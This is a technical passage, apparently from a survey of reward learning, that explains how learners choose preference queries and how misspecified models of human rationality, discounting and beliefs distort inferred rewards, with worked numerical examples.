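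*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to engineers who write reward functions by trial and error. The learner offers the engineer a small set of candidate reward functions, and the engineer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. The learner infers that this behaviour is probably better, by the true reward, than the behaviour the other candidates lead to, but it doesn't assume that the chosen function is correct.

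A question can be useful even if every reward function it offers is wrong. Suppose one function makes a kitchen robot clear the table quickly but break two plates, while another makes it so careful that it never finishes. The engineer wants neither, but choosing between them shows whether broken plates are worse than an uncleared table. No demonstration by a competent person would reveal this. In the experiments, choosing questions this way led to substantially better behaviour in new environments than learning from a single reward function the engineer had written.

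These questions take more computing than comparisons between recordings, because the learner has to find the best policy for every candidate it offers. The engineer may also have to watch several behaviours before picking one.

### Learning only the differences that matter

A learner that maximises information about the reward may ask about details that don't affect what it will do. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, replace information gain with a measure of how alike the remaining rewards are. For each question, the learner considers every possible answer, imagines drawing two rewards from the posterior that would result, and scores how similar they are:

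score = E over answers of E over r, r′ of f(r, r′)

The method selects the question with the highest expected similarity between rewards, as measured by a function f that the designer chooses. For example, f can measure whether two rewards predict the same answers, rank recordings similarly, or have a small EPIC distance.

Take the earlier example in which staying on the grass earns 1 per step and going to the hall earns 9, 11 or 20, all equally likely. Going is best in the last two cases. Let f be 1 if two rewards have the same best policy and 0 otherwise, and suppose the person never makes a mistake:

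| Question | Information gain | Expected similarity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is going better than something worth 15? | 0.92 bits | 0.67 |
| Is going better than staying forever, worth 10? | 0.92 bits | 1 |

The two questions have the same information gain, but the answer to the second gives the learner everything it needs, while the answer to the first may leave it unable to decide between going and staying. Bajgar and colleagues' PAC-EIG has the same aim but uses a fixed criterion based on regret, whereas f can express other purposes.

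An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues asks the person to compare two paths, each the best under one plausible reward but poor under the other. This finds the best path sooner than choosing questions by information gain, but the learner has to compute the best path for any reward it considers. Ellis and colleagues avoid this computation by using a score that needs only samples from the current posterior.

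Their approach is especially useful for transfer, because the learner can ask about recordings from a simulator while f measures similarity on paths from the real robot. Ellis and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem, a simulated assistive robot and real language data. In the best case, it was 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transfer to a new domain. The method needs a representative sample of situations from the new domain, because the learner won't ask about conditions the designer leaves out, such as icy roads.

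### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers train language models on rewards learned from comparisons between responses, and they often use hundreds of thousands of comparisons. This is the largest use of comparison queries, so choosing the queries even modestly better could save a lot of work.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) treats the last layer of a reward model as a weighted sum of features, so the standard theory of experimental design applies. If two responses differ by x in a feature and the person prefers the first with probability p, the answer adds x² p(1 − p) to the information about that feature's weight. This is the same curvature that Villin and colleagues use to choose environments. A larger difference increases x² but pushes p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks p(1 − p), so the most informative comparisons have a fairly predictable but not certain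 answer. For a true weight of 1, the best difference is about 2.4, at which the person gives the same answer 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models. Two of the eight, both based on this theory, gave the best and most stable results.

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the learner should concentrate on pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose the learner is confident that one response is better than another by 2 to 8 points, and that the difference in a second pair is between −0.5 and 1.5. It should ask about the second pair, because the winner of the first is already clear. A learner designed only to reduce uncertainty would ask about the first pair, because its range is wider.

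This can save many questions. In one of their examples, d unrelated pairs have a difference of 1, except one, whose difference is ε. Asking where the range is widest takes on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first takes 10,000 answers and the second 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun's rule favors close pairs, which are the hardest for people to judge, because it has a different goal from the advice to ask easy questions. Zhao and Jun want the learner to get the winner of every pair right, however small the difference, and only repeated answers can settle a pair that is nearly tied. If the goal is low regret, the learner can often leave such a pair undecided, because choosing the wrong response would lose very little.

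The largest reported reduction in comparisons is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a nine-billion-parameter model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the results of using 200,000. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses. A reward model with 100 slightly different final layers predicts the winner of every pair, and the learner requests a comparison of the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

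This rule avoids the flaw in volume removal, because all 100 predictions for two identical responses are 50% and so don't vary. But only part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing the pairs. The method that needed 200,000 comparisons collected them all from the original model before training started, while the new one kept updating the model and asking about its latest responses. A version that kept updating the model but chose pairs at random also did much better than the method that collected everything first. Asghari and colleagues conclude that updating the model and choosing the pairs each save a lot of data. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extends a fitted curve well beyond their data.

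Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from choosing. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their learner picked the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Here are some of the results, measured by how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before this training:

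| Task | Model | Judge | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Each figure is an average over three runs. In the last row, the model's general abilities also collapsed in some runs with random pairs, but in none with chosen pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs may make fragile models more stable, but they don't recommend it as a default because it lengthened each round from 9 seconds to 181.

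I don't think these results count against choosing questions in general. Responses can be unpredictable because a prompt has many good answers, and treating that unpredictability as a reason to ask is the mistake that kept an earlier learner asking about the jail. Picking the largest predicted difference then selects the pairs whose winner the learner is already most sure of, which Zhao and Jun's rule would usually ask about last. Shen and colleagues note that this second step can help a learner that is looking for good responses and doesn't need an accurate reward everywhere. Even so, random pairs take almost no work to choose, and any more elaborate rule should have to outperform them.

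Exploration may also become less useful during training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports diminishing returns from it once the reward model predicts the answers well.

AI models supplied the answers in both the DeepMind study and the one by Oh and colleagues. If people had supplied them, an extra three minutes of computing per round might have been worth it to ask fewer questions. But people might have struggled with the chosen pairs, because they need longer to compare two long answers about monetary policy than two single words, while a simulated judge can compare both equally quickly.

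## When the demonstrator does not behave as assumed

Most of the demonstrators so far were simulations that followed the learner's own model of how people choose. Real people misjudge how long a task will take, give in to temptation and hold false beliefs about the world. A learner with the wrong model of these failings can collect unlimited data and still infer the wrong reward.

### A planner and a reward that are both reversed

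Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn from someone's behaviour when we don't know how rational they are. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

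Suppose a person on the grass always goes to the hall. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Going earns 10.62 and staying earns 1 | Picks the best policy |
| Going earns −10.62 and staying earns −1 | Picks the worst policy |
| The action the person takes earns 1, and any other earns 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Everything earns 0 | Goes, whatever the reward |

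A learner that adopted the reversed explanation and planned well for the reversed reward would stay on the grass forever. That loses only 0.62 here, but in general such a learner would do whatever the person liked least.

Someone who maximises a reward and someone who minimises its negative behave identically in every environment, so the learner can't tell them apart by moving walls or changing how doors work. The earlier results rely on the assumption that the person plans at least fairly well, which rules out someone who minimises their reward.

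Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less abstract example, in which Alice is playing poker with a hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. But Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Both explanations fit what she did, although the two rewards are exact opposites.

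Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior would not lead to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits also produces the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in the last two rows of the table need little more than the policy, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs. A realistic account of a person would need far more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate and for wine.

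The proofs hold for any programming language that can express these few operations briefly. The claim that a realistic account must be much longer is a plausible conjecture. Even without that conjecture, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its negative.

### What a learner can assume instead

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. Economists make a strong assumption by treating every choice as the best one given what the person knows, as Rawat and Rust explain.

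*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests weaker assumptions about the demonstrator. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumed the student overvalued short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might even delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

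Their learner assumes the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed planner, so the learner needs a further assumption. It can assume that the person is close to optimal, or start with tasks where the person's reward function is known. Suppose we give someone 10.62 points for going and 1 point for each step of staying. If they go, they are evidently trying to collect points, not to avoid them. This inference assumes that they care about the points.

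When the person's rewards are known for some tasks, the learner trains a neural network, the planner, to predict the person's behaviour from the environment and the reward. In a new task, it keeps the planner fixed and adjusts the reward until the predictions match what the person does. When no rewards are known, it trains the planner and the reward together but pushes the planner towards optimal behaviour.

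Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner from simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted. This could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong planner. But the network only approximated planning, and its errors reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Better networks could reduce these errors, but the learner would still need either known rewards or the assumption that people are fairly good at what they do. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from a points game might not describe how the same person drives.

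### Which errors are harmless

If every model of a person is somewhat wrong, we need to know which errors a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes one model of behaviour when the person follows another. They call the learner's model robust to this error if the learned reward always has the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter version requires both rewards to rank all policies the same way.

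| Learner's model | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Only a wrong β |

The Boltzmann model does well on best policies because it treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one. The model fails for the entropy-regularised person who stays on the grass 80% of the time, because that person's most frequent action isn't the best one.

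A learner can infer the best policy correctly and still get the sizes of the rewards wrong. Suppose a person has two options and presses the wrong key 5% of the time, however much is at stake. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 will never infer that one option is better than the other by more than log 19, or about 2.9. If the person is avoiding a fall that would reduce their reward by 20, the learner will still avoid the fall in the same situation. But if avoiding it later reduces the reward by 5, the learner will choose to fall.

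### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by Skalse and Abate, proves a result about discount factors for any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, which includes all three. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards can be at least 0.5, where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to still give a nearly correct ranking.

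Suppose a person can walk straight home, which earns 0, or go through a shop. Entering the shop earns a, and walking home from it earns b one step later, so the detour is worth a + γb. The person has γ = 0.90 and β = 1, and really earns 1 for entering the shop and nothing for leaving it. They take the detour 73% of the time. The learner wrongly assumes γ = 0.91 and concludes from the 73% that a + 0.91b = 1. All of these rewards then fit:

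| Reward for entering (a) | Reward for leaving (b) | Value of the detour, γ = 0.91 | Value of the detour, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −90 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| −181 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

The rows differ by potential shaping with γ = 0.91, so the learner can't tell them apart. But the detour is a mistake under the last row's rewards and the person's real discount factor. A learner that had assumed 0.90 could also have ended up with extreme rewards, but the detour would have been worth 1 under all of them.

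The same construction works for any error in γ. Raising b by x and lowering a by 0.91x changes the detour's value by −0.01x at the true discount factor. If the error were only 0.001, x would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. The full proof extends this to every environment in which the person's actions affect what happens next.

This is a worst case, and there are two ways to avoid it in the example. If the learner also plans with γ = 0.91, it will take the detour, because the two errors cancel. If the learner knows that every reward is between −10 and 10, it can infer that the detour is worth at least 0.9 at the true discount factor. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards can remove the problem, as long as the true reward is within those limits.

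Fixing the reward of one action doesn't fully protect the learner from a wrong discount factor either. In the example of the entropy-regularised person on the grass, a learner that knows going earns 10.62 but assumes γ = 0.89 infers a reward of 1.12 for staying instead of 1. At the true discount factor of 0.9, it then values staying forever at 11.2 and never goes to the hall. It loses only 0.62, because staying forever is actually worth 10.

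A person's choices may not fit any single discount factor. Shah and colleagues note that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but sometimes prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. The first choice requires a daily discount factor above 0.909, and the second requires one below it. Some learners allow for this by modelling the person as discounting most steeply over short delays.

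### When the person is wrong about the world

A person plans according to their beliefs about the environment's dynamics, but the learner usually assumes those beliefs are correct. Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, any mismatch between the believed and real dynamics can be as harmful as a wrong discount factor.

The paper illustrates this with a grid whose floor may be slippery. Suppose a person believes that pressing "right" moves them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. They earn −1 for a straight move and 2 for a diagonal one, so they expect to earn 1 on average and press "right". The floor is actually dry, so every move is straight. A learner that assumes the person knows this will conclude that they like moving straight right, even though they dislike it.

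False beliefs can also mislead a learner when the rewards are more ordinary. Suppose the entropy-regularised person still earns 1 for staying on the grass and 10.62 for each attempt to go, but wrongly believes the door sticks half the time. They expect to earn the reward for going more than once, so they stay only 36% of the time. A learner that knows the reward for going, and assumes the person knows the door works, infers a reward of about 0.09 for staying. If the hall then closed and the only other exit earned 5, the learner would take that exit, although staying forever is worth 10 to the person.

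Someone who used the door every day would soon correct this belief. A learner that chooses unusual environments is more likely to get demonstrations from people who haven't had enough experience there to correct their mistaken beliefs.

Known rewards also help here. If the learner knew both rewards on the grass, it could infer that a person who stayed 80% of the time was acting as if the door worked, and that one who stayed 36% of the time was acting as if it stuck half the time. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues developed a way to model a person's false beliefs. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes this method among several attempts to go beyond noisy rationality.

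### Does a better model give a better reward?

That paper reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Skalse and Abate do. It proves that if people's behavior meets certain conditions, the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model would reliably improve the learned reward. In simulations with various biases, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the learned reward.

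Skalse and Abate prove almost the opposite. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward that nearly reverses the true ranking of policies. Suppose staying earns 1 in the grass-and-hall world. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 stays 49.98% of the time if going earns 10.01 and 50.25% if it earns 9.99. These two demonstrators want opposite things, but a tiny error in measuring their behaviour could cause one to be mistaken for the other.

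The two results measure error differently. The optimistic paper uses the ordinary distance between rewards, which is only 0.02 here. The STARC distance is as large as it can be, but confusing the two rewards loses at most 0.01, as with the similar pair earlier. Skalse and Abate's more serious objection is that the optimistic result assumes a single reward fits the data best. That is rarely true of demonstrations from one environment.

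Experiments support improving the model of the demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of many psychological models in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. The study also shows that a bias can be useful if the learner knows about it. Suppose a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which one the person prefers. An optimist reveals that preference by risking the hole to reach the larger reward.

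### Assuming the wrong β

As before, if a demonstrator chooses one option four times as often as another, the implied advantage is (log 4)/β. If the true β is 1, the advantage is 1.39, but a learner that assumes β = 2 will infer 0.69 and halve every other advantage too. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the table of errors lists a wrong β as harmless.

The error stops being harmless when the learner has to compare the reward with something in fixed units. If choosing the better option means giving up 1 extra unit, the person would still gain 0.39 overall, but the learner would calculate a loss of 0.31.

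The same problem arises when a learner combines kinds of data that have different values of β. Suppose a person answers comparisons with β = 2 but gives demonstrations with β = 0.5 because the controls are awkward, and the learner assumes β = 1 for both. The scenery on a route raises the person's reward by 1, but the learner infers 2 from the comparisons. The delay on that route lowers it by 3, but the learner infers 1.5 from the demonstrations. The learner therefore takes the scenic route, which leaves the person worse off by 2.

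With little data, a β that is too high also makes the learner overconfident. Suppose a person choosing between two options mistakenly picks the one whose reward is lower by 2. Under the true reward, the probability of this mistake is 12% if the learner assumes β = 1, but 0.005% if β = 5. The learner would then need a lot more evidence before it again assigned the true reward a substantial probability. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulations that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. They recommend choosing a low value when in doubt.

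Measuring β is better than assuming it, but choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that the learner needs a known reward to calibrate against. Ghosal and colleagues gave people four known reward functions, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that best explained the answers. In grids where simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true value. Fitting β also helped with simulated people who had systematic biases, and with real people in a user study.

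The value of β also affects which questions are worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons for reliable people, but less informative for unreliable ones, even when β was the same for both kinds of question. Collecting demonstrations first, as is common, can therefore waste questions on someone who finds the task hard.

### The added error term

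Villin and colleagues' guarantee for choosing environments assumes a known β. Villin and colleagues extend it to a person who acts as if they had a slightly different reward from their true one. The learner's regret in each available environment is then at most on the order of

(the error that shrinks with more demonstrations) + ε_mis

where ε_mis is the most that the demonstrator loses in any of those environments, by their own true reward:

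ε_mis = max over P of [J(π\*, r, P) − J(π_person, r, P)]

The learner can therefore do about as well as the person it learns from, but more demonstrations can't remove the person's own errors.

A wrong β fits this description, because someone with β = 1 acts like someone with β = 2 and rewards half as large. In this case

ε_mis ≤ (β_true/β_assumed − 1)² C

where C measures how strongly the person's reward affects behaviour in the most sensitive environment. If the true β is 1, assuming 2 gives a bound of 0.25C, while assuming 1.1 gives only 0.008C. All of this loss comes from acting with the wrong amount of randomness. An agent that ignored the entropy bonus would lose nothing.

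The proof requires the mismatch to be very small. With β = 20 and 100 steps, as in Villin and colleagues' experiments, and with features and weights of length 1, β could be wrong by only about 0.0005%. The proof doesn't cover a β that is wrong by a factor of two, so the formula is more useful for understanding the loss than for bounding it.

The extension also requires the person to act on the same slightly wrong reward in every environment. Someone with a false belief about one door doesn't do this. They seem to assign staying a reward of 0.09 beside that door and 1 everywhere else.

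### When asking changes the answer

A learner that chooses its questions can make some of these errors worse. Binary search and many of the best starting states lead to choices between options the person values almost equally, where even a slight bias can decide the answer. Suppose someone values an apple at 2.5 pears but adds 0.3 pears to the value of whichever option appears first. A learner that always shows the apple first will settle on 2.8 pears, however many questions it asks. It can cancel this bias by swapping the order in half of the questions.

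Other effects are harder to cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. If a random number can do this, a first question about eight pears could raise the value a person puts on an apple. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. A learner that chooses each question based on the last answer can't easily randomise that order.

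A learner can also go wrong by assuming that a person judges unfamiliar situations as reliably as familiar ones. Suppose it can ask about a rare hazard, where one option is better by 4, or about a familiar choice, where one is better by 1, and doesn't know which option is better in either case. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it expects 0.87 bits of information from the hazard question and 0.16 from the familiar one. But if the person has never met the hazard and answers with β = 0.1, the hazard question gives only 0.03 bits. The learner will keep asking about hazards and will trust the answers far too much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman that lets β vary with the question and the person. A learner could use this to avoid the mistake if it could estimate how β varies.

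Someone who is asked a question also knows that they are teaching. The people who walked back and forth over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe would not have done so if they had not been teaching. A β measured during ordinary work may therefore not describe how people answer questions. It is safer to measure β from answers to the same kind of question, as Ghosal and colleagues do.

Answering also takes effort, and a learner can mistake reluctance to make that effort for a preference. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) notes that people may weigh the benefit to the robot against their own effort, and may avoid difficult kinds of feedback unless that feedback is especially informative. Suppose correcting a robot's path would improve it by 1 but takes effort that the person counts as a loss of 1. With β = 1, they will correct it half the time. A learner that ignores the effort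 will conclude that the two paths are equally good. The learner could estimate the effort from how often the person corrects paths when it already knows how much each correction is worth.
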